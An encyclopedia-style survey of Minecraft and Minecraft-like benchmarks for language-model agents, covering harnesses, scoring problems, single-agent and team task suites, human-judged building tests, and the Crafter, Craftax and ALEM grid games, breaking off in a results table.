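# Minecraft-like benchmarks for language-model agents and their scripted opponents

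## Minecraft, language-model agents and the problem of scoring open play

Minecraft is a video game about gathering materials and building things with them. Artificial intelligence researchers have used it as a test bed for about a decade. In many current tests, the player is an LLM agent. This is a large language model (LLM), which reads and writes text, connected to software that lets it repeatedly observe the game and act in it. A benchmark is a standard set of such tests with a rule for scoring them. Some benchmarks run in Minecraft itself and others in simpler games that imitate it. A few add an opponent, usually a player or team that follows a fixed program and competes with the agent for points.

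### The game

The Swedish company Mojang Studios released Minecraft in 2011 and has sold over 425 million copies. The world consists of cubic blocks of dirt, stone, wood, ore and other materials. A player breaks blocks, picks up what drops and crafts it into other items. Logs become planks, planks become sticks, and sticks with stone make a pickaxe. Better tools give access to better materials, so the player has to make or collect a series of other items before getting most of the valuable ones.

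The world contains animals and monsters, which players call mobs. Players can kill cows and chickens for food. Zombies and skeletons appear at night or in dark caves, and the creeper walks up to the player and explodes. In Survival mode, the ordinary way to play, a player who loses all health dies, drops everything they were carrying and respawns, or reappears, at a set point in the same world. The dropped items vanish after five minutes unless someone collects them. A player who dies therefore loses time and equipment, but the game continues.

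Several people can play in one world by joining a server, where they can cooperate, trade or fight. The server's operator can set the time of day, move players around and turn off fighting between them, which makes it easier to stage a controlled match. An algorithm builds each new world from a number called the seed, and different seeds produce different coasts, forests and caves.

Minecraft sets no goal, but by convention a player has "beaten" it after killing the Ender Dragon, a monster in a separate dimension called the End. To get there, the player builds a portal to an underworld called the Nether to collect one ingredient, hunts a particular kind of creature for a second, and uses the two to find and open an underground gateway. After the dragon dies, the credits roll, and the player returns to the world and can keep playing indefinitely.

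### Agents and harnesses

A language model cannot break a block on its own. It needs software, called a harness, to describe the game in a form it can process, turn its reply into a move and report what happened.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a Minecraft-like survival game with exploration, crafting and combat, built for teams of LLM agents. At each step, the harness prompts each agent with the rules, a description of the agent's surroundings, the legal actions, the last eight observations and actions, any messages from teammates and the agent's own scratchpad. The model must reply in a fixed format with exactly one valid action, and it may add reasoning, a message to the team or a new scratchpad note. The harness extracts the action, the game advances by one step, and the harness writes a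 new prompt from the result. An agent's only memory of earlier steps is what the harness includes in that prompt.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, formalizes this picture. It defines a harness as three procedures: one builds the model's context, one executes the model's action and collects the new observation, and one determines when to stop. An agent is the model together with its harness. Under the definition in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a single question and answer is the simplest case of an agent, one that may call its model only once and takes no action outside that call.

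The pairing matters when comparing models in a league table, because a test of an agent tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The measured differences between harnesses are large. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on the same 274 office and software tasks. Nine of the models scored between 5.0 and 9.5 points higher, out of 100, in their best harness than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in one harness and 25.9 in another. The differences may not be the same size in games, but harnesses affect game scores too. In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), which tests models on ordinary video games, more than three quarters of the models often scored zero on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the courtroom game Ace Attorney until they had harness support. For Sokoban, part of that support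 was a symbolic description of the board taken directly from the game's data, so the model did not have to interpret a picture.

### Scoring a game without a goal

Minecraft has no equivalent of the win, loss or draw that ends a chess game. Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) faced this as a practical problem in *MineRL* when they set up a server to record people playing. On set tasks such as chopping wood, the server paid players in-game currency in proportion to the task's reward. Free Survival play had no known reward, so the server paid them for the time they spent.

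Choosing a goal helps when a program can recognise success. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) divides its Minecraft tasks by this criterion. Each "programmatic" task has a success function, which takes the current state of the world and returns 1 or 0. For "craft a gold pickaxe", the function need only check for the pickaxe, regardless of how the player got it. "Creative" tasks, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside, have no such function. Many different buildings would meet that description, so somebody has to look at the result and judge it.

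Even programmatic tasks are hard to score when an agent fails, because there are many valid ways to complete them. If every failure scores 0, an agent that nearly finished gets the same score as one that made no progress. Partial credit distinguishes them, but it requires a list of intermediate steps, and an agent that makes real progress by an unlisted route gets no credit.

The game's length also makes it hard to score. Guss and colleagues estimate that a single player would need several hundred hours to obtain everything in the game's hierarchy of items. Worlds also differ, so one run from one starting point is weak evidence of an agent's ability. An agent that spawns beside a forest has an easier start than one that spawns in a desert. Evaluators usually deal with this by repeating the task, and Fan and colleagues recommend 100 episodes (complete plays) per task. That is practical for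 a task of two minutes. But the whole game took four AI agents 27 hours and 14 minutes in Faldor, Singh and Raileanu's *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), and 100 such runs, one after another, would take nearly four months.

Benchmark designers can make open play measurable in four ways. A fixed goal replaces the player's own aims with a condition or quantity that a program can check. A bounded arena keeps everything relevant within a short walk and makes the terrain much the same in every run. A time limit gives every run the same length, so the amounts achieved can be compared. An opponent provides a relative standard where no absolute one exists, because the agent only has to do better than the opponent. Many benchmarks use one or two of these methods. *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines all four in two-minute matches between teams.

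Every device also removes part of what made the game interesting to test, which raises a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. An agent can succeed in Minecraft because it explores well or because its training data included the Minecraft wiki. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) was meant to measure exploration in general, so it used a language model, given a reference sheet of Minecraft's rules, to discard every task that depended mainly on knowledge peculiar to the game, such as odd crafting recipes. This left 1,497 of 3,382 tasks. Choosing what to discard is a judgement, and this choice would be wrong for a score meant to show that an agent plays Minecraft well, because knowing the recipes is part of that ability. The validity of a score therefore depends on the claim it is used to support.

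### What "open-ended" means

Papers on Minecraft routinely describe the game as open-ended. The term can mean that an environment has a very large but finite set of goals, or that its goals are unlimited. Tessera and colleagues state in a footnote that they use the finite sense. ALEM generates new worlds and coordination tasks for each episode, but draws them from a finite space.

They contrast this with Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, who try to make the unlimited kind precise. Their definition concerns a system that produces a sequence of artifacts (designs, strategies, discoveries) and an observer who tries to predict them. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting the artifact at time $T$ after studying everything up to time $t$. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

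- **Novelty:** for any $t$ and any later $T$, there is a still later $T'$ with $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$. Something harder to predict is always on the way.
- **Learnability:** whenever $t < t' < T$, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$. Studying more of the history always helps.

A television showing static fails on novelty, since an observer who has learned the statistics of the noise has nothing left to learn. One that jumps between unrelated channels fails on learnability, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next. Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that stay open-ended only for a limited time. Their example is AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its new behaviour began to level off after about a month of training, so even 25 billion variants did not supply unlimited goals.

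Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, write that the field still has no coherent definition of open-endedness, and object that a system can keep producing novel, learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They propose to count an environment as open-ended only if an agent can keep improving by acquiring useful information, with the amount of information needed to earn its rewards growing in proportion to time. They work this out for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward. They show that a bandit with a finite number $N$ of actions can never qualify, because specifying the best action takes at most $\log N$ units of information however long the agent plays. The theorem does not apply directly to Minecraft, which is not a bandit, but it suggests why a fixed list of tasks, however long,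 differs from a world with unlimited goals.

The finite meaning is the realistic one for benchmarks. Tessera and colleagues report scores as a percentage of the maximum achievable reward, which requires that a maximum exist. Fan and colleagues argue that capable agents need an environment with an unlimited variety of goals, but they could publish only a finite list of 3,141.

### History, 2019 to 2023

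The early Minecraft benchmarks were not for language models. MineRL, in 2019, provided more than 500 hours of recorded human play for programs to imitate, and six tasks with time limits: reaching a location, chopping trees, and obtaining an iron pickaxe, a diamond, cooked meat or a bed. A competition that year used only the diamond task. Entrants trained neural networks that received a 64-by-64-pixel image and a list of the relevant items the player was carrying. The first item on the way to a diamond earned 1 point, and each later item earned twice as much as the one before it, except the diamond, which earned four times as much. More than 1,000 participants registered. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that no team obtained a diamond; the best reached the penultimate item in the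 chain. MineDojo, in 2022, had 1,581 programmatic tasks and 1,560 creative ones. To score the creative tasks without paying human judges, Fan and colleagues trained a model on YouTube videos of Minecraft to rate how well a clip of play matches a written instruction. Its ratings agreed well with human ones on the tasks they checked.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to Minecraft through Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library for controlling a player in the game. GPT-4 first proposes a task suited to the agent's inventory and surroundings, then writes JavaScript to carry it out. The code can call control primitives, which are ready-made functions for compound actions such as mining a block and picking up what drops. After the program runs, GPT-4 receives any error messages and feedback from the game, such as that it needs two more planks to make a stick,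 and revises the code. A second instance of GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete. Programs that work are saved in a library for reuse, and after four unsuccessful rounds the agent moves on to another task. In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager collected 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the rival LLM agents. It was also the only agent to make a diamond tool, but it did so in one run out of three, which is thin evidence. Wang and colleagues chose not to compare Voyager with agents that work from the screen, because Mineflayer spares the model from interpreting images and controlling the player's movements directly. Other agents have since adopted the design, including those in PillagerBench, which also act by writing JavaScript for Mineflayer.

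## The kinds of Minecraft benchmark

Minecraft benchmarks differ mainly in the tasks they set and in who judges the result. Some give a single agent a list of tasks, some pair it with a human player, and others need a team of agents. The judge can be a program that inspects the game, a language model that looks at a recording, or a person. High scores on two benchmarks may therefore reflect quite different abilities.

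### Task suites for one agent

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *MCU* that much of MineDojo's long task list was hard to use. Some entries were duplicates, such as "build a nether portal" and "make a nether portal". Others, such as designing and building a transportation system for a city, would be extremely hard even for people. Only the programmatic tasks came in a form that researchers could run and score.

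Their replacement, MCU (Minecraft Universe), has 3,452 "atomic" tasks in 11 categories. An atomic task is a goal, such as "mine stone", with no fixed tool, place or weather. Before each run, OpenAI's GPT-4o chooses the landscape, the player's equipment and the nearby animals. It then checks its own work, and a trial in the game confirms that the set-up runs. If the task is to hunt sheep and GPT-4o has supplied only cows, it has to try again. Researchers can also join atomic tasks with "and", "or" or "then" and add conditions, such as mining an oak log bare-handed and then crafting sticks.

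GPT-4o is also the judge. For each task it first writes criteria under six headings: progress, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors and creativity. It then looks at one in every 30 frames of the recording and scores each heading from 0 to 1.

Zheng and colleagues report 91.5% agreement between these judgements and human ratings, but the figure covers only the easier cases. Expert players compared pairs of recordings of the same task, and the researchers dropped ties and pairs in which both attempts were bad, leaving 236 pairs. The 91.5 is an F1 score, which combines how often the judge's picks are right with how many of the right picks it finds, averaged over the six headings. The score for progress, the heading closest to plain success or failure, was 84, and only 62 on crafting tasks.

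In a second test, people and GPT-4o scored single recordings. The correlation between GPT-4o's scores and people's was 0.78 for progress and 0.63 for creativity, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Between two people scoring the same recording, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.69. GPT-4o therefore agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other, which is stronger support for using it as a judge than the 91.5% figure.

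Zheng and colleagues tested four neural networks that play through simulated mouse and keyboard input. None were LLM agents, and the study excluded any agent that bypasses those controls, as Mineflayer agents do. The results still show why a suite needs many tasks and varied conditions. One version of the network VPT, trained to obtain diamonds, scored 0.90 for making a crafting table from scratch and 0 for tilling soil and planting seeds. GROOT, the best of the four, copies a task from a demonstration video. It scored 0.85 for sleeping in a bed in front of it on open ground, but 0.50 when the bed was inside a house. In some failed runs it opened a chest instead or walked out of the house.

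Ju and colleagues, who built MineExplorer, have a different criticism of suites like MCU. A model can complete a task because it has memorised Minecraft's odder rules, without working anything out from its surroundings, or fail because it doesn't know a recipe, even if it explores well. Their filter rejected 56% of the tasks they took from MCU's pool. This supports their criticism, although a single language model, Claude Opus 4.6, made every decision.

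From the remaining tasks, Ju and colleagues built 1,039 test instances, and human reviewers rejected about a fifth of them, leaving 813. Each instance consists of one to four linked tasks. The instructions leave out some of the necessary steps. For example, an agent may be told to get a block but not that it needs a tool to mine it, so it has to work that out and find the tool. A program checks milestones along the way, such as whether an item is in the inventory or the player has entered a certain area.

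Eighteen models that can interpret images had three minutes of game time to attempt each instance. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 77.7% of the single tasks but only 23.9% of the linked ones, and 12.3% of those with four links. More time would probably not have helped much, because its successful attempts took about seven seconds of game time on average. Its most common failure was in navigation.

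Opus 4.6 had also helped write the instances, and the human reviewers assessed them by watching its attempts. Ju and colleagues argue that fixed milestone rules and human review limit any advantage this gave the model. Testing it on instances written by a different model would be a better check.

Agents can also avoid exploring because their tools do it for them. When a typical Mineflayer agent calls a function to mine diamond ore, the function searches all the terrain the server has loaded around the player, including blocks behind solid rock. The agent can then walk straight to ore it has never seen. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which researchers can turn this access on or off. When it is off, the agent and its tools can use only what has been in the agent's line of sight or what its own actions have revealed.

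EviCraft has two tasks. One gives the agent an hour of game time to work through 22 milestones towards opening the portal to the End, with a top score of 300. The other counts how many different items the agent collects in two hours. A program scores both from the true state of the game. Six models played in the same ten worlds, five times per world with each setting.

In the milestone task, three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs without access to hidden blocks and in 76% to 94% with it. The strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 154.4 without access, and all three mid-sized models beat that score with access, so the interface made more difference than the choice of model. The restricted version is still feasible. In a separate test of the diamond stage, human operators with the same tools and limited information succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts, while DeepSeek v4.1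 Flash succeeded in 11.

The Gemini team's victory over the Ender Dragon does not show that agents have overcome the difficulties that MineExplorer measures, because the team played through Mineflayer. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that Mineflayer gave their agents the positions of blocks behind rock and even the dragon's internal state, while MineExplorer's models had to work from images.

### Playing alongside a person

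Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues (2026) built *MineNPC-Task* from requests that experienced players made during live sessions with an agent. They turned the requests into reusable templates, each listing the information the agent needs and the conditions for success. In most other task suites, researchers or language models choose the tasks.

The agent first shows the player a short plan, usually of three to five subtasks. If it lacks a necessary detail, it may ask one question. For example, a player at the entrance to a mine might ask for a pickaxe, and the agent might ask whether to bring the iron or the diamond one. The agent can save the answer as a preference, and it can also save places the player has named, such as a weapon store.

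A validator compares the state of the game before and after each subtask. It checks the agent's inventory, equipment and position, nearby blocks and creatures, and recent chat, then returns a pass or fail with a short reason. A run does not count if the agent uses administrator commands to create items or teleport, reads the world's seed, or scans terrain beyond what the server has loaded.

That last limit is looser than it sounds, because Mohan Doss and colleagues treat loaded terrain as a practical substitute for what the agent can see, and loaded terrain includes buried blocks. EviCraft suggests that access to buried blocks matters. When Yi, Zhang and colleagues restricted what two models could see and ask about, but let their tools keep reading hidden blocks, the models recovered 70% and 98% of the advantage that full access gave them.

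Mohan Doss and colleagues had eight players work with an agent running GPT-4o on 44 tasks, divided into 216 subtasks. The agent failed 71 subtasks (about 33%). Faulty code was the most common cause in the published breakdown, followed by problems with tools and inventory. Players often rescued a failed task by simplifying the request or giving coordinates, and five of the eight eventually completed a task that had failed. The final outcome therefore depends partly on the player's skill at managing the agent. Because the study tested only one model, its results cannot show how much a better one would help.

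### Teams of agents

Cooperative benchmarks put several agents in the same world and give them a shared goal. *VillagerAgent* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early one, VillagerBench, with three kinds of task:

- **Construction:** the agents divide up the work of building from a written blueprint, which gives the position and orientation of each block.
- **Cooking:** they hunt or harvest the ingredients for a cake or rabbit stew, then bring them together.
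- **Escape rooms:** they operate mechanisms in the right order to solve a puzzle.

Adding an agent can make the division of work less even. *CausalMACE* (2025) used VillagerBench and reported a balance score that rises as the agents' active times become more similar. For VillagerAgent, the multi-agent system that came with the benchmark, this score averaged 92% with two agents and 80% with three. In cooking, it fell from 95% to 63%.

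*Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025) focuses on communication. Its benchmark, MineCollab, has 90 cooking, 100 crafting and 30 construction test tasks for teams of two to five agents. The agents choose from 47 ready-made commands, such as one that finds another player and hands over an item, so they seldom need to write code. A program scores each cooking or crafting attempt 1 or 0. For construction, it measures how closely the building matches the blueprint.

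Ingredients, tools and knowledge are often split between agents, so they have to talk. In a variant called "Hell's Kitchen", one agent might have to bake a cake while its teammate holds the recipe. When agents had to pass on detailed plans like this, performance fell by about 15% ("as much as 15%" in the abstract, "over 15%" in the main text). Success rates also fell as teams grew, from up to 90% with two agents to below 30% with five, even though a larger team could in principle divide the work further. Agents duplicated each other's work, competed for the same furnace and sometimes demolished what a teammate had just built.

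Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the models tested, with 0.64 in cooking, 0.47 in crafting and 0.36 in construction. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may coordinate better. Faldor and colleagues gave their four Gemini agents no roles, but the agents settled into different jobs and warned each other of dangers. When one drowned carrying all twelve of the items needed to open the End portal, it and a teammate each told a third agent where the items were and how much time was left to recover them. The third agent reached them with two and a half minutes to spare. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single run, and Faldor and colleagues did not compare the team with an agent working alone.

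MineCollab gives agents little reason to hurry. *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TickingCollabBench, a benchmark built around tasks in which delay causes failure. In one, the agents must identify an approaching flood of lava, water or snow and build a suitable shelter before it arrives. In another, they mine blocks that disappear after a short time. The third is a fight with a powerful "boss" monster that keeps summoning weaker ones. Depending on the task, the agents differ in tools, speed, health or range of vision, so how they divide the work matters.

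To check that these tasks really need a team, Yi, Wang and colleagues estimate how long the most capable agent would take alone, as a fraction of the time allowed:

$$\mathcal{N}=\min_a\left(\sum_k\frac{W_k}{r_{a,k}}\right)\Big/T_{\max}$$

Here $W_k$ is the amount of work of type $k$, such as blocks to mine or enemy health to remove, $r_{a,k}$ is how fast agent $a$ does that work, and $T_{\max}$ is the time limit. If $\mathcal{N}$ is greater than 1, no agent could finish alone in time, even if it spent no time walking or planning. The average $\mathcal{N}$ is between 1.1 and 1.4 for the three kinds of task. MineCollab's cooking and crafting tasks score higher, at 1.87 and 1.76, so they also need teamwork. The new element in TickingCollabBench is the deadline. On average, agents have between 25 and 44 seconds before an irreversible failure, depending on the task.

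GPT-5.1 drafted 250 versions of each kind of task, and a program removed those that looked impossible, leaving 634 of the 750. For the shelter task, at least one agent must have a tool strong enough for the required blocks, and the map must contain enough material to shelter everyone. The time before the disaster must also be at least twice the estimated time needed to gather materials and build.

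These checks cannot guarantee that a task is possible, because the best schedule for such a team is too hard to compute exactly. For comparison, Yi, Wang and colleagues wrote an ordinary scheduling program and gave it full information about the events in the game. It succeeded in 91% of shelter tasks, 80% of mining tasks and 59% of boss fights. It may have failed because some tasks are impossible or because its scheduling rules are imperfect, so 100% may not be a realistic target for an agent.

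With one agent directing the team, GPT-5.1 succeeded in 42%, 62% and 28% of these tasks when the game paused while the model was thinking, and in 15%, 5% and 6% in real time. Each reply took about 20 seconds, which left time for only one or two decisions before something went irreversibly wrong. DeepSeek-R1, the other model tested, also failed almost every real-time task. The real-time scores therefore reflect the models' speed as much as their ability to plan.

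### Tasks that people judge

The BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 had four tasks that, like MineDojo's creative tasks, need a human judge: find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, build a pen and bring a pair of animals into it, and add a house to a village in the local style without damaging the village. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) turned these tasks into a standing benchmark.

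In one kind of benchmark, a judge watches recordings of two agents attempting the same task and decides which did better. TrueSkill, a rating system for games, converts the results into a score for each agent. The published data contain 3,049 comparisons of 17 agents: entries from 13 competition teams, two simple baselines and two human experts. The experts scored 2.43 and 2.17, the best competition entry scored 0.73, and an agent acting at random scored −1.35. None of the competition entries was a modern LLM agent.

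The judges also answered more specific questions, and their answers revealed problems that a pass-or-fail test would miss. The top entry produced waterfalls at a rate fairly close to the human experts', but it chose worse locations and took worse photographs. The drawback is that the comparisons took 273 hours of human work. Milani and colleagues published the recordings so that researchers can compare a new agent with the existing ones without repeating all the old evaluations.

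MC-Bench reduces that cost by inviting the public to judge. According to dig.watch's *AI models compete in Minecraft building contests*, high-school student Adi Singh created the site. Users enter a prompt, AI models write code that builds it in Minecraft, and users vote for the structure they prefer. Creative Collaboration's *A high schooler built a website that lets you challenge AI models* (2025) explains that users find out which model made each building only after voting. This prevents a model's reputation from influencing the vote. The number of tasks isn't fixed, because users can keep inventing prompts. A good result shows that people like a model's buildings, but it is little evidence that the model could gather the materials or survive long enough to build one.

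Other building tests focus more on how the agent builds. *MineCEraft* (2026) uses the same agent software as MineCollab and instructs the agent to respect real-world construction constraints. It records the order in which the agent places and removes blocks, so researchers can examine the steps as well as the finished structure.

### Where opponents fit in

Few of these benchmarks include an opponent. Yi, Wang and colleagues checked nine earlier Minecraft benchmarks for time pressure or a risk of failure. Four had neither, and four had them only in combat or survival tasks. PillagerBench was the only one where an opposing team created the pressure.

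Mobs can still make a task very hard. The four Gemini agents died 605 times before they beat the game, mostly because of monsters, even though they played on Easy difficulty. But a zombie or a dragon does not compete with the player for points, and killing the player does not add to any rival's score.

BASALT and MC-Bench rank agents against each other, but the agents never interact, so none has to deal with interference or respond to what another is doing. In PillagerBench, the agents share an arena with a scripted opposing team, so a good plan has to take that team into account.

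| Benchmark | Goal | Judge | Opponent | Source of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCU | Complete one task or a combination | GPT-4o, from a recording | None; mobs in some tasks | Starting conditions written by GPT-4o |
| MineExplorer | Work out and complete unstated steps | Program | None; mobs in some tasks | 813 prepared instances |
| EviCraft | Progress towards the End, or collect varied items | Program | None; mobs | Ten worlds; access to hidden blocks on or off |
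| MineNPC-Task | Carry out a player's requests | Validator | None; mobs in some tasks | Requests from different players |
| VillagerBench | Build, cook or escape as a team | Program | None | Blueprints, recipes and puzzle rooms |
| MineCollab | Build, cook or craft as a team | Program | None | Generated goals, blueprints and starting resources |
| TickingCollabBench | Shelter, mine or fight before time runs out | Program | None; a boss and other mobs in one task | Generated teams, maps and events |
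| BASALT | Find a cave; make a waterfall, pen or house | People comparing recordings | None in the world | Different world seeds |
| MC-Bench | Build what a prompt describes | Public vote | None in the world | Users' prompts |
| PillagerBench | Outscore another team | Program | Scripted team | Different scenarios and opponents |

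## Smaller worlds built to resemble Minecraft

Minecraft runs slowly and has no built-in score, so some researchers have rebuilt its cycle of gathering, crafting and surviving as a small game on a flat grid. One series of these games began with Crafter (2021), followed by Craftax (2024) and ALEM (2026), which tests teams of LLM agents. Each later game keeps most of the previous one's rules and adds something harder.

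### Crafter

Hafner built Crafter (*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, 2021) because Minecraft had four problems as a research tool. The learning methods of the time could not solve the game, it was unclear how to score an agent, the game ran slowly, and its need for Java and a graphical display made it awkward to use.

Crafter keeps the core of Survival mode, with a simplified chain of tools that leads from a wooden pickaxe to a diamond. The player also has to eat, drink and sleep. The world is much smaller than Minecraft's, at 64 by 64 cells, and the player sees only the nine-by-seven patch around them. There are only 17 actions, such as moving north or making a stone sword, and the game advances one step per action. Cows, zombies and skeletons are the only creatures. Death is harsher than in Minecraft because it ends the episode.

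Like Minecraft, Crafter builds its maps from seeds (procedural generation), and it makes a new map for every episode. A noise function gives neighbouring cells similar values, so lakes, grassland and mountains form patches. The algorithm then places objects at random in suitable areas, such as trees in forests and skeletons in caves. Changing the map is meant to stop agents from succeeding by memorising a sequence of moves. Agents can more or less do that in Atari games, an older standard test, because the games unfold in almost the same way every time.

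The seed also determines every random event in the game, so the same seed and actions produce the same episode, and researchers can put different agents in identical worlds. Procedural generation changes the map but not the rules, so an agent that already knows which pickaxe it needs to mine iron can use that knowledge in every world.

For scoring, Hafner defined 22 achievements, from collecting wood to collecting a diamond. If $s_i$ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent reaches achievement $i$, the Crafter score is

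$$S=\exp\left(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\right)-1$$

The logarithm gives rare achievements more weight. An agent that goes from never collecting a diamond to collecting one in 1% of episodes adds 0.69 to the sum. Going from collecting wood in 90% of episodes to 95% adds only 0.05. Human experts scored 50.5, the best trained agent scored 10.0 and random play scored 1.6. The gap between people and agents looks larger than it was because an agent's score covers all its training episodes, including the early ones when it had learned almost nothing.

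Crafter shows its world as an image, so researchers who want a language model to play it write a program that describes the game in words. In *AgentKit* (2024), the description covers the four neighbouring cells, the two nearest objects of each kind in view, the player's health and other levels, and the remaining achievements. *SmartPlay* (2023) also gave models a manual taken from the source file of Hafner's paper. *AgentKit* points out that this was a poor manual, because Hafner was not writing for players and left out many details they need.

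Researchers have not settled on one text version of Crafter. BALROG, a suite of games for testing language models, scores Crafter by the percentage of milestones reached instead of Hafner's formula, according to Epoch AI. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) gave its agents a fuller description than BALROG's and the whole history of the episode, and stopped play after 2,000 actions instead of Hafner's 10,000. *ZeroHero* (2026) kept BALROG's instructions and showed the model at most four earlier turns. Crafter scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

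### Craftax

Crafter is much faster than Minecraft, but still too slow for experiments that need billions of steps. Crafter runs on an ordinary processor while the neural network learns on a graphics processor (GPU), and moving data between the two takes time. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) rewrote the game in JAX, a library that compiles Python code to run on a GPU, so thousands of copies of the game can run on the GPU alongside the network.

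The rewritten game, Craftax-Classic, copies Crafter's rules closely and runs about 250 times as fast. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, reached 90% of the maximum reward in 51 minutes on one GPU. That took a billion steps, a thousand times Hafner's limit. A person playing without a break, at the speed the researchers played, would need more than six years to take that many steps.

After the old game was more or less solved, Matthews and colleagues made a harder one called Craftax. It has 65 achievements and adds features of the dungeon game NetHack, including nine floors, 19 kinds of creature, spells, armour and a final battle. The effect of each colour of potion is randomised every episode, so the player has to drink potions to learn what they do. One of the researchers, who knew the game thoroughly, played for about five hours before first completing every achievement in a single run.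 The trained agents learned the basic achievements but made no appreciable progress beyond the first dungeon floor.

A fast game also allows a language model to act as a trainer instead of a player. In *CODE-SHARP*, Bornemann, Amadori and Cully (2026) gave a model the source code of Craftax-Classic and had it write small programs. Each program rewards a neural network for one skill and lists the skills that must come first. The agents trained this way were the only ones in the comparison that could reliably make iron tools and mine diamonds.

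LLM agents that play the game directly gain much less from the speed, because the model has to write a reply at every step. Tessera and colleagues needed 10 to 30 hours on three GPUs to run one model through 20 episodes of ALEM. They could train neural networks for a billion steps of the same game in under two days on a single GPU.

### From one player to a team

*Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, November 2025) introduced two multiplayer versions of Craftax. At the time, the best agent in the single-player game still averaged only 18% of the maximum reward. Craftax-MA keeps the original rules and allows any number of agents. In tests with up to four, each agent earned less as the team grew. Competition for food, water and stone was probably one reason.

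Agents in Craftax-MA don't have to cooperate, since one player can finish Craftax alone. In Craftax-Coop, three players depend on one another because only the miner can make pickaxes, only the forager can gather food and water, and only the warrior can make stone swords or better ones. Players can send each other raw materials over any distance and revive dead teammates. The episode ends only when all three are dead.

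The trained agents learned some trading. With one algorithm, miners regularly supplied the stone that warriors needed for swords. But most agents died of hunger or thirst, even though each team had a forager who could have fed them. Al Omari and colleagues suggest that this happened because an agent that fails to share water loses nothing until many steps later. When they added a small immediate reward for keeping food and water in stock, scores rose noticeably. More training helped less, with an increase from one billion steps to five billion raising the score by only 2% of the maximum. Neither game had a text interface at that point, so neither was ready for LLM agents.

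### How ALEM makes agents work together

ALEM extends Craftax-Coop with a text interface. It can present the game to a trained network as an array of numbers, to a language model as a written description and to a person as a picture, so all three can play the same episode under the same rules. A typical line of the description names an object and gives its direction and coordinates, for example a tree three steps north.

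ALEM adds joint tasks. When it generates a world, it assigns these tasks to some of the trees, ores, creatures and building sites, and sets how many agents each one needs and when they have to act. A team therefore cannot rely on a plan that worked in the last episode.

In a synchronous task, two or three agents stand on different sides of a target, face it and act in the same step. Some of these tasks always fail if an agent tries alone, while others can succeed with one agent but give a bonus when several act together. An agent with a teammate between it and the target will hit the teammate. In a handover task, one agent starts the job and another has to finish it within a few steps. If nobody finishes a building in time, the site resets and the first agent gets the materials back.

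Some goals combine several of these demands. To make a diamond pickaxe, the team needs an epic forge, which agents must build together from ten stone, three iron and two coal. Two agents then have to craft the pickaxe at the forge in the same step.

ALEM also makes the roles less strict. A warrior, who can never make a pickaxe in Craftax-Coop, can try to make one in ALEM. A specialist always succeeds, and a non-specialist succeeds with probability $1-\alpha$, where the difficulty parameter $\alpha$ is 0.3 on Easy, 0.6 on Medium and 0.9 on Hard. If attempts are independent, a non-specialist needs $1/(1-\alpha)$ attempts on average to succeed, and the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-\alpha^n$.

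A warrior trying to make a wooden pickaxe on Easy has a 70% chance of success per attempt, so it needs 1.4 attempts on average and has a 99.8% chance of succeeding within five. On Hard, the chance per attempt drops to 10%, so the warrior needs ten attempts on average and has only a 41% chance of succeeding within five. Agents can trade raw materials but not tools, so on Hard the warrior is usually better off asking the miner for ore than mining it.

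The same parameter controls timing. Handover windows range from 9 to 17 steps on Easy and from 3 to 6 on Hard. An agent that attempts one of the optional joint tasks alone fails 30% of the time on Easy and 90% on Hard. Raising $\alpha$ makes joint tasks harder to carry out but does not change how many there are in the world.

### How 13 models did

Tessera and colleagues tested 13 language models, each in a team with two copies of itself. They divided ALEM's 93 achievements into base achievements, which mostly come from Craftax, and coordination achievements, which come from joint tasks. An achievement counts once per episode if any member of the team reaches it. The table gives scores as a percentage of the maximum reward in each category.

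| Team | Easy, total | Hard, base | Hard, coordination | Hard, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 26.6 | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |
| Trained agents (1 billion steps) | 21.4 | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Scripted team with full information | 31.1 | 7.3 | 17.0 | 11.4 |
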